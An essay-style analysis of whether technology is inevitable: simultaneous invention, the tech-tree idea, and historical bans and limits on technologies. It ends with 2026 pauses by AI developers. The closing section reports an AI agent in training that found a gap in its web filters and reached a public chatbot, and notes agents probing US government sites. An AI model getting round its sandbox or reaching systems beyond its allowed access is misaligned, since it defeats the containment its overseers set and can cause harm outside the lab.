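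AI is harder to inspect than missile silos, which satellites can count. Large data centres are visible from above, but outside observers cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to estimate how fast the company was advancing, and a rival government would have less reason to cooperate. But verification is partly a technical problem, and researchers can work on it as they work on AI itself.

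### What theory can settle without data

Some common arguments fail whatever the facts about AI are. That one company cannot stop a technology does not show that all companies and governments together could not, just as voters together decide an election even though no one voter can. It is also wrong to infer that people control a technology because they make every part of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose freely and get a result that neither wanted.

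Theory can show which observations would count against each account, but it cannot show how likely a rival is to hold back, how much damage a disaster would do, or how fast those who refuse a technology lose ground.

| Account | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Heilbroner | Societies independently developing later stages of production without the earlier ones |
| Winner | People regularly foreseeing a technology's wider effects and preventing the harmful ones |
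| Hughes | Large, old systems changing direction as cheaply as small, new ones |
| Pinch and Bijker | The same design winning everywhere, however much its users' goals and influence differ |
| Dafoe | Refusers doing as well as adopters over long periods of strong competition |

Researchers could test Heilbroner's and Dafoe's accounts against long records covering many societies or firms, but those records may be a poor guide to the next few years of AI, because so few companies lead the field. One firm's refusal changes almost nothing in an industry of a thousand similar firms, but an agreement among the five leading AI developers could immediately change the pace of development, at least until another company caught up.

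## Simultaneous inventions and separate civilisations

Robert Heilbroner believed that inventions must come in a certain order, but he knew of no empirical studies of the question. History offers two rough tests of this idea. If the order is largely fixed, several people should often arrive at the same invention at about the same time, and civilisations that never met should develop much the same tools.

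Barnett and colleagues think history bears out both predictions, and they conclude that the tech tree, or network of inventions, is "discovered, not forged". They argue that once the prerequisites for the next step exist, somebody soon takes it. Besides the aluminium process of 1886, they cite the jet engine, which Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed independently in the 1930s, and the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on February 14, 1876, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical device the same day. From AI, Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after they estimate enough computing power became available.

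Barnett and colleagues begin their comparison of civilisations in 1519, when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico. The peoples of the Americas had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, stone monuments and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer from these similarities that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

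### What a tech tree leaves open

The tech tree comes from *Civilization*, a 1980 board game that inspired a much more famous computer game in 1991. In the magazine Asterisk, the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes a tree he compiled from real history, with more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections. He accepts the complaint that the game makes progress look predetermined, but he defends the basic structure because every invention builds on something earlier.

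A technology tree fixes the order of two inventions only if one of them requires the other. If ten inventions all require glass but none requires any of the others, people could make them in any of 3,628,800 orders. For example, glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans began building mechanical clocks.

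In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, uses this freedom to argue against Barnett and colleagues. He compares their view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them, since making a bigger shield doesn't require a bigger arrow. Deliberately speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones is known as differential technological development. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with coal and oil.

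### How scholars counted multiples

Sociologists call a discovery or invention a "multiple" if two or more people made it independently, and a "singleton" if only one person did. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples in 1922. Technology writer Kevin Kelly's chapter *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) reports that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist, though nobody can know them in advance.

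Ogburn and Thomas listed multiples and did not count singletons, so their list cannot show which is more common. The sociologist Robert Merton nevertheless proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog. He thought many singletons only look unique because other researchers heard the news and stopped. This does happen. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions when he saw that others had begun to pursue them. But Merton's proposal is hard to test if every singleton can count as an interrupted multiple.

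Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support without mentioning a caveat he added two years later. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which were "still poorly identified" because historians rarely know how many people worked on a problem and failed. He warned that a discovery could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time, if funders tried to avoid duplication by paying only one team per problem.

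The definition of a multiple is also loose. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999), an encyclopedia entry, requires only that the results be "similar" and says that they are often, but not always, simultaneous. Merton included rediscoveries made years later. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both count as inventors of calculus, although their methods differed.

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) shows how much the definition matters. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 major inventions from between 1800 and 1970 and looked for three kinds of multiple:

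- Somebody else described a workable version. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs built one, though he could almost certainly not have made it work with the materials of the time.
- Somebody else made a serious attempt, even if it failed, as Wilhelm Ostwald did with ammonia before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.
- Somebody else succeeded or came close.

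Counting all three kinds, 105 of the inventions (55%) were multiples, but only 72 (38%) met the strictest standard. The legal scholar Mark Lemley puts the share much higher in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He says surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

Potter also had to decide which inventors were independent. Thomas Hancock is sometimes credited alongside Charles Goodyear with vulcanising rubber, but he apparently began only after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Basic facts can be uncertain even in famous cases. Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Gray according to Potter, but three hours after him according to Kelly.

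### Multiples and missed discoveries

Even a perfect count of multiples would not show that somebody finds everything. Suppose each possible discovery attracts an average of m independent discoverers within some period, and chance determines how many it actually gets. The probability that exactly k people make it then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = m^k · e^(−m) / k!

If m is the average number of people who independently make each possible discovery, the chance that nobody makes a given discovery is e^(−m), and the chance that exactly one person does is m · e^(−m). Discoveries made by two or more people are multiples. If m is 1, then out of 100 possible discoveries, about 37 are made by nobody, 37 by one person, and 26 by two or more. A historian would see only the 63 that were made, 42% of them multiples.

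| Average number of discoverers (m) | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Two or more find it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

The psychologist Dean Simonton found that this distribution closely fits the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The lists contain no singletons or missed discoveries, but m can be estimated from the ratio of triple discoveries to double ones, which is m/3. If m is 1, there should be three doubles for every triple. Extrapolating from this to the number of missed discoveries is risky, because several variants of the model produce the same distribution of multiples but imply different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes.

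Kelly takes Simonton's statistics as evidence that inventors are nearly interchangeable, as they should be if inventions are inevitable. Simonton concluded differently, writing in the paper's summary (in his *Abstracts 1-199*) that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail altogether and that technical advance is therefore "to a large measure indeterminate". A later analysis of 579 multiples supported chance as the explanation more than the spirit of the times or individual genius. If discovery depends on chance, inventors are interchangeable, but some possible discoveries may never be made.

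The simple model also assumes that all discoveries are equally attractive. If instead 100 possible discoveries attracted an average of three discoverers each, and 900 obscure ones attracted an average of 0.1, about 47% of the discoveries people made would be multiples. That is only slightly more than when m is 1 for every discovery, but people would miss 82% of what they could have found. A determinist can reply that most of the missed discoveries would be obscure, which is a good reply if people can recognise in advance which discoveries will matter.

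### How many discoveries have a backup

Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* tries to measure how often researchers duplicate one another's work, beyond the famous cases. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Assuming the scientists were halfway through on average, Clancy estimates the risk for a whole project at about 2.5%. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, register their results before publication, so overlaps are easy to find, and the rate among their proteins was 2.9%. American patent officials handled 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the 6.3 million successful applications filed in the same period.

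If somebody abandons an idea and there is a 2–3% chance each year that another person publishes it, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54–67%. Clancy thinks the annual chance might be 10% for an important idea, which would reduce the chance of it remaining unpublished to 12%. Some evidence suggests that important work attracts more competitors. Papers on proteins that several teams had studied received an average of 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy concludes that the trunk of human knowledge is fairly secure but that the positions of its "branches and twigs" are not.

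The argument from simultaneous invention is weakest for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Lemley notes that inventions truly made only once often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Potter thinks this problem may be small, since his list includes inventions that people recognised as important only later, and more than half of the whole list were still invented independently more than once. But his list could not include an important invention that everybody missed.

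### Comparing separate civilisations

The Spanish had not invented most of what they shared with the Aztecs. Their zero, for example, came from India by way of Arab mathematicians. The comparison is therefore between two hemispheres, each with many peoples who learned from one another, so it counts as one case of convergence rather than a separate case for each Old World country.

Kelly's comparison is more systematic. He used a list by the archaeologist John Troeng of 53 prehistoric inventions that appeared separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. Their order in the three regions correlated at 0.93, where 1 would mean identical sequences. For 22 of the inventions, which also appeared in the Americas, the correlation was 0.85. Some of the agreement has no obvious practical cause. For example, rock art came before sewing everywhere, although sewing does not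 require it.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Randomly shuffling 53 inventions within each of four successive eras would still leave a rank correlation of about 0.94 with the original order. Kelly's figure therefore shows that the broad order was similar, but not that each invention followed the last in a fixed sequence. Troeng's list also contains only inventions that all three Old World regions made, so inventions missing from one region could not lower the correlation.

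Drago's best counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built raised limestone roads, one more than 60 miles long. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

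The Incas are a doubtful example of a people overlooking wheeled transport, since llamas are small and many Inca roads climbed mountainsides by stairs. Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, argues that a delay needs explaining only if the invention was technically possible and had a market. There may have been no market for carts in the Andes. A wheelbarrow seems more likely to have been useful on a flat Maya road. Europeans also overlooked the wheelbarrow, and had used carts for thousands of years before it became common in Europe in the later Middle Ages.

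Drago adds that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state and coordinated in other ways. Ilija Lichkovski, another critic of Barnett and colleagues, accuses them of choosing similarities and playing down differences. The Aztecs lacked Spain's ocean-going ships and overseas empire, and these differences mattered a great deal to them after the Spanish landed in 1519.

Modern wars have separated scientists for shorter periods but left much better records. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and Clancy reports that the two sides' research topics grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. When contact resumed, the American Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.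 These differences are evidence against close convergence, although Clancy notes that the reunion did not clearly have a large effect on the quality of American mathematics. Perhaps each side had already found the most important results, or had heard about them.

### Whether a delay counts against inevitability

Determinists can treat all these cases as delays, since Mexico City now has cars, states cover nearly all the world's land, and researchers have worked out how the Romans made their durable concrete, a recipe lost for nearly two thousand years. Drago calls this answer unfalsifiable, like any prediction without a date. He also objects that it confuses invention with diffusion. The Spanish brought carts to Mexico, so nobody can know whether Mesoamericans would eventually have built their own.

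Drago makes the same charge against the claim that people cannot forgo technologies with a decisive advantage, since Barnett and colleagues judge the advantage by the outcome. Determinists could answer such charges by naming an invention's prerequisites and a deadline. Barnett and colleagues partly do this when they give two years for GPT-4, but that covers only the last step. Drago points out that Google published the design behind modern language models, although it might have earned more by keeping it secret, and that donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at the start. If he is right that such choices brought advanced AI decades closer, people's decisions helped determine when the prerequisites arrived.

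To estimate the usual delay, Potter asked Anthropic's model Claude when each of 166 major inventions first became possible, in an exercise excerpted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. By Claude's estimates, 150 of them (90%) appeared within 50 years of the date when they would have been straightforward to invent, including all 60 that date from after 1900. But 30 appeared more than a century after they first became plausible, and eight of those took more than a thousand years. Some of the long waits were for medical tools such as the stethoscope. Potter stresses that the dates are an AI model's guesses, and the list leaves out anything that nobody has invented yet.

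Lichkovski argues that small delays and accidents accumulate over thousands of inventions, causing histories to diverge. Whether this happens depends on how many people are searching. Suppose each of 50 inventions requires the one before it, and people can make at most one per decade. With an average of three discoverers per decade for each step, the series takes about 53 decades instead of the minimum of 50. With an average of one, it takes about 79. Accidents therefore make little difference to a popular line of research but can delay a neglected one by centuries.

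A short delay can also have large consequences. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States used atomic bombs in August 1945. If the discovery had come three years later, the Second World War would probably have ended before any country had an atomic bomb.

Lichkovski also argues that a few people and moments matter far more than the rest. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. A report might have led to nuclear war. This is a strong reply to the claim by Barnett and colleagues that the course of civilisation is already fixed, because no one else was on duty to make the same decision if Petrov had not. It is weaker evidence about inventions, since more than one person often invents the same thing independently.

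### The same idea in different forms

Kelly believes that technology follows a largely predetermined path, but only at the level of general concepts. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable but its shape and materials were not. Historians have listed 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and their bulbs had different filaments, wires and bases. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may think of the same possibility, but fewer than one in ten see how to achieve it, and usually only one gets an invention widely adopted. His numbers are illustrative, but this narrowing explains why an idea can be common while the version that people end up using depends on a few individuals.

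Separate inventors also arrive at the same form when physics leaves few alternatives. Hunters in South America and Southeast Asia independently invented the blowgun, with similar padded darts, poisoned tips and the same awkward way of holding the tube. Concrete allows more variety, and the cement that 19th-century builders adopted did much the same job as the Roman kind with a different recipe. Barnett and colleagues predict that AI will replace workers instead of assisting them, so their argument needs AI, like the blowgun, to have few workable forms. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that somebody would have built capable AI, but it offers little support for a prediction about the form AI will take.

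People can also do different things with the same discovery. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately worked out a formula for when a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Wartime secrecy makes this one of the clearest recorded cases of independent discovery, although all six teams started from the same published physics. Kelly reports that four teams treated the formula as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two went on to build the bomb.

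## Attempts to limit or refuse a technology

Even when people know how to make a technology, governments, professions and companies have often tried to decide whether they or others will make it. Barnett and colleagues draw on these attempts to argue that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it gives its adopters "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", although people may manage to delay it or regulate its use.

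Whether a limit on a technology holds depends partly on how much adopters stand to gain and whether they have an equally good alternative. A limit can also fail because nobody can see who is breaking it, or succeed because only a few people have to agree. For each case, the tables in this section show these four factors and how long the limit held.

### Presses, spinning machines, codes and bombs

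| Limit | Incentive to break it | Substitutes | Visibility | Who decided | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press licensing | Large for printers and religious reformers | Copying by hand, at far greater cost | Presses were hard to hide, books easy to smuggle | Monarchs and churches | About six weeks for a total ban in France; 1538 to 1695, with gaps, for licensing in England |
| Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery | Very large for foreign manufacturers | Hand spinning | Officials could search crates but not memories | Parliament | 1774 to 1843, but an American mill had copied the machines by 1790 |
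| US controls on exporting encryption | Large for software companies and online trade | Weaker codes, foreign products | Very low once software was online | The US government | Until 2000 for most commercial products, with leaks from 1991 |
| Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons | Very large for a threatened state | Protection by a nuclear ally | Fairly high, since bombs need special materials and large plants | Governments, by treaty and pressure | Since 1970, with nine nuclear states today |

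Barnett and colleagues say that Catholic monarchies tried to control the press and failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. This is true of France. In January 1535 Francis I banned all printing on pain of hanging, but he suspended the order within weeks, and French Protestants later got many of their books from Geneva. It is much less true of Spain, the most powerful Catholic monarchy of the time. From 1558 a Spaniard could be put to death for printing or importing unlicensed books, and Protestantism almost disappeared there, though probably more because of the Inquisition than the licensing law. Spain's rulers wanted to control what people printed rather than give up printing, and for a long time they largely succeeded.

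Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery is a better example of failure. By one common estimate, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took about 50,000 hours by hand and about 300 hours with the best machines of 1795. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was running copies of the machines in Rhode Island. Richard Arkwright had patented the original in 1769, so Britain kept its lead over America for about 20 years. The ban was not the only reason for that lead, because a country also needed mechanics and capital to use the machines.

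American export controls allowed companies to sell weak encryption abroad but not strong encryption. For much of the 1990s, the limit for most exported software was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to try enough of them to break a message in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so breaking a 128-bit key, which Americans could use domestically, would have taken about 300 million billion billion times as long.

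Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program for strong encryption called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Barnett and colleagues mention the prosecution of developers, but the government investigated Zimmermann for three years and never charged him. They also say the effort to restrict encryption collapsed within five years. That fits the Clipper Chip, a government-designed device with a spare key for the police, which officials announced in 1993 and soon abandoned. But the export controls on encryption were older and lasted until 2000.

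A single leak was enough to defeat the limits on machinery and on encryption, because anyone with ordinary materials could use the leaked knowledge. Soviet spies also stole the design of an American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed several years and enormous plants to produce the plutonium. Because a bomb program required such plants, later governments had something physical to inspect.

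In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Aaron Thierry, who researches the role of scientists in the climate movement, makes this comparison in a social media thread arguing that AI is not inevitable. Thierry (2026) writes that treaties and export controls limited the spread of "the most powerful weapon ever built". But Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between his figure and the actual number doesn't measure what diplomacy achieved.

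The histories of particular countries are better evidence. Most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so. Sweden worked on a bomb for years and gave it up in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their programmes under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them.

Partial restraint of this kind can be very valuable. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs that might fight each other, while 25 would make 300. Barnett and colleagues judge restraint by whether anyone built the weapons at all. That standard is right for someone who wants to know whether a technology will exist, but it leaves out most of what the limits achieved.

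### What biologists and armies have left alone

| Technology | Incentive | Substitutes | Visibility | Who decided | How long the limit has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | High for scientists, and later for companies | Safer experiments of a similar kind | Low until publication | Scientists, then research funders | About seven months for the moratorium; funders relaxed the rules that followed within a few years |
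| Human cloning | Small | Other fertility treatment | Low at first | Legislatures and doctors | Since the late 1990s, with no credible breach |
| Heritable gene editing | Modest, but could grow | Embryo screening for most inherited diseases | Low | Legislatures, doctors and scientists | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria | Small so far | Making mirror-image molecules chemically | Low | Scientists | Since 2024, before anyone could make them |
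| Blinding lasers | Small | Bullets, and lasers that only dazzle | High after use in battle | Governments, by treaty | Since 1995 |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked other scientists to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Thierry cites this as a case where the people closest to a technology chose to slow it down. They did slow it down, but only briefly, and by 1982 regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. Asilomar shows that a small field can stop for safety, but it provides little evidence about whether people can give up a technology.

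Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. A simpler reason for caution about this example is that cloning people may not have been practical for most of that time. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, and researchers did not clone monkeys by the same method until about 20 years later. The bans have therefore faced little pressure from anyone able to clone people safely.

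Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting person can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, partly because there were safer ways to protect the girls from infection, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One researcher with fairly ordinary equipment had broken a worldwide norm, and others found out mainly because he wanted them to, but his example was not widely followed.

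The rule on embryo editing could be harder to uphold if the technique became safe and let parents give their children better health or higher intelligence. In 2025 an American startup, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to digest them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards such organisms, argued that nobody should make them unless new evidence showed they were safe. They thought the ability to make them was at least ten years away. Unlike the other cases here, this was an attempt to stop a technology before it worked, which Barnett and colleagues say people can't do if the technology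 is useful enough. But the usefulness of mirror life is doubtful, because the most promising application, drugs that the body breaks down slowly, doesn't require living mirror cells.

Blinding lasers worked, and Thierry notes that China was marketing one in the 1990s when it and other major powers agreed to ban them. He concludes that rivals can leave a working weapon "on the shelf", which is true at least when they lose little by it. They lost little here because a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot them instead, and the treaty still allows lasers that damage enemy sensors.

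### Trillion-dollar temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm it would have done to others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them in detail. The estimates in the table come from *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of his work, and the starting dates come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

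| Technology | Estimated value | Substitutes | Visibility | Who decided | How long the limit has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year | Cutting emissions, adapting to warming | High if used on a large scale | Climate scientists and campaigners | Since 1974, though research grew after 2006 |
| Nuclear power | Up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity | High | Legislatures, regulators and voters | Varies by country; in the US, since 1964 |
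| Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Billions or trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives | Ordinary clinical trials | High, since regulators examine the data | Ethics boards | Until after several vaccines had been approved |

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Its estimated benefits are between 100 and 10,000 times its cost. AI Impacts nevertheless finds it unsurprising that nobody has used it on a large scale, because the damage from warming is still fairly low and geoengineering would work within months or years, so governments can wait. The lack of research needs more explanation. Opponents objected to experiments because nobody had shown geoengineering to be safe, which would itself have required experiments. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number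 of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years, so the views of a few respected scientists had apparently held back the field.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers had run at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, but ethics boards still had good reason to hesitate. People will blame a board that approves a trial in which a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone will blame a board that rejects a trial for the deaths a faster vaccine would have prevented.

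The sums at stake may not be strong evidence that people can resist temptation, because, as AI Impacts points out, nobody knows who could have captured the value. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines wasn't changing quickly, so Pfizer or Moderna might have earned little extra by selling theirs two months sooner, however many lives that saved. AI Impacts can't say whether the temptation in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

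The doubt applies to some cases more than others. A country that received 5% of the benefits of geoengineering would gain $50–500 billion a year, far more than the whole programme would cost. The better explanation for its restraint is that the largest benefits are decades away and its neighbours might blame it for any drought in the meantime. Some investors now expect to capture part of the value, and in 2025 they put $60 million into Stardust, a company that hopes to sell reflective particles to governments.

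Barnett and colleagues' rule covers only advantages "to those who adopt it", so it may not apply to a technology worth trillions to humanity. The three studies refute a looser belief, common in discussions of AI, that people never forgo a technology worth a fortune. AI is probably harder to resist than geoengineering or challenge trials, because its developers expect to collect much of the money. AI Impacts also points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, limits that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

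### How well the rule holds up

Most of the cases fit the rule that limits fail when a technology offers large, quick gains and hold when it offers little. People obtained spinning machines and strong encryption despite the law, while the limits on cloning, blinding lasers and mirror bacteria have held.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the rule that governments don't refuse a technology whose advantages are large, quick and irreplaceable. For a country like South Korea, with a hostile neighbour that has had the bomb since 2006, the military advantage is about as large and quick as any technology could offer. The usual explanation for South Korea's restraint is that the United States promises to defend it, which provides some of the deterrence a bomb would. That explanation fits the rule, but if an alliance counts as a substitute, governments can choose to make a technology replaceable.

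The rule also leaves out how easily violations can be detected, which can make a ban much more effective against one weapon than against another that is similarly dangerous. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast programme to develop them. A plant that grows dangerous bacteria can look much like one that makes vaccines, whereas a country that enriches uranium or tests a nuclear bomb is much more likely to be caught.

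As Drago noticed, the main difficulty is deciding which advantages are "overwhelming" without looking at what happened. Judgments made in advance can be unreliable. AI Impacts lists one such case, in which governments were slow to pursue nuclear weapons early in the Second World War, although the weapon turned out to be decisive. American officials made the opposite mistake with supersonic airliners in the 1960s, when they expected airlines to buy hundreds and feared losing the market to Europe. Thierry counts as restraint Congress's decision to stop funding the American version in 1971 and the government's 1973 ban on supersonic flights over land. Only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service, so the temptation, which seemed large at the time, would look small to a historian.

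Limiting a technology can also shrink its advantage over substitutes. AI Impacts reports that until around 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of plants by a constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced building, so engineers learned less. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, a plant costs 80% of the original price after one doubling and 51% after three. A country that stopped after one doubling would later compare nuclear power with coal at a price over 50% higher than it might have paid. Barnett and colleagues say nuclear power was easy to restrict because substitutes were nearly as cheap. That was partly true from the start, but the restrictions also made substitutes more competitive by keeping nuclear power expensive.

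A fair test would therefore need estimates, made at the time, of how much adopters would gain, how soon, and at whose expense. For AI, those estimates range from a modest rise in productivity to permanent military dominance, so people who accept the rule can still disagree about whether it applies to AI.

### Offering something better

Supporters of differential technological development try to speed up a safer technology that people will want more than the risky one. They aim to avoid a ban, which people would have a strong incentive to resist because it would make them give up something useful.

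Drago's main example is renewable energy. From 2000, Germany guaranteed a generous price for solar power for 20 years, although it could not yet compete with coal. More orders led to more factories and cheaper panels, which now cost less than a hundredth of what they did in the mid-1970s. Because governments decided to buy solar power before it was worth buying, it gained the learning process that nuclear power lost.

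Drago writes that renewables are close to half of total electricity production, but that is roughly their share of the world's generating capacity. Their share of production is about a third, because the sun doesn't always shine. World coal use reached a record in 2024. Subsidies have changed what people build, but so far the new capacity has done more to meet new demand than to replace the old technology.

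The replacement of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, went further because governments combined a substitute with a ban. According to Thierry, manufacturers insisted for years that there was no workable alternative, then found one when a ban was on the way. In this case the threat of a ban helped produce the substitute, although people sometimes assume that a limit can work only if a substitute already exists.

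Drago wants AI developers to do something similar by building systems that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. He expects people to pay for these tools to help them keep their jobs. But he acknowledges that the comparison with energy is optimistic. Serious climate damage came long after industrialisation, which left decades to develop alternatives. If AI replaces many workers within a few years, they will have less money to spend on tools that compete with it. He thinks AI that assists people could then end up like nuclear energy, which was once feasible but too expensive compared with the alternatives.

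Drago's approach also requires somebody to recognise the danger early and build the safer technology first. Cryptographers have done this at least once. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST began looking for codes that could withstand a quantum computer, and it published the first standards in 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer able to break existing codes.

### One company's pause

AI developers have tried restraint several times in 2026, mostly after accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped some training after the Hugging Face incident in July, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in August while smaller ones continued. Anthropic had also announced a pause by early September. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter both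 companies had endorsed, but both pauses also followed incidents in which AI agents caused trouble outside the laboratory.

OpenAI's most complete pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to the company's account quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated this decision to about September 25 and reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. OpenAI had resumed training by October 24, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training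 after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's pause was closer to an airline grounding its planes after a fault than to a country giving up nuclear weapons. By the measures used for the older cases, the incentive to keep going was very large and the pause was short. OpenAI could still sell its existing models. No government had ordered it to stop, and outsiders could not easily have checked whether it had.

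OpenAI's pause does count against the strongest claims about competition, that a company which stops even briefly is lost. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came at "a real competitive cost", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports, but the company could bear it. If AI's abilities keep doubling every four months, as METR's measure of task length has, a rival that kept going would have improved by about 17% in the four weeks between OpenAI's decision and the Reuters report. The rival would improve by 27% in six weeks and eightfold in a year, so one company can withstand a short pause much more easily than a long one.

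Competition for customers continued up to the wider pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other on about September 22, two days after the incident. President Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Getting every company to stop

On November 30, Anthropic said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. It is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training, during which it will not use a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants regulators to require 60 to 90 days. These details come from InfoQ's Chinese report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), whose title quotes a user's comment and means "I really hope Google crushes them." The comment makes a fair point about voluntary restraint, since customers may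 switch to a company that hasn't slowed down.

Companies therefore want their rivals to accept the same limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

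OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring the threshold by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next fragment of text. A lower score is better. The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's results as logarithms, which correspond to a perplexity of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for models that began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a set perplexity until they can monitor their models well enough.

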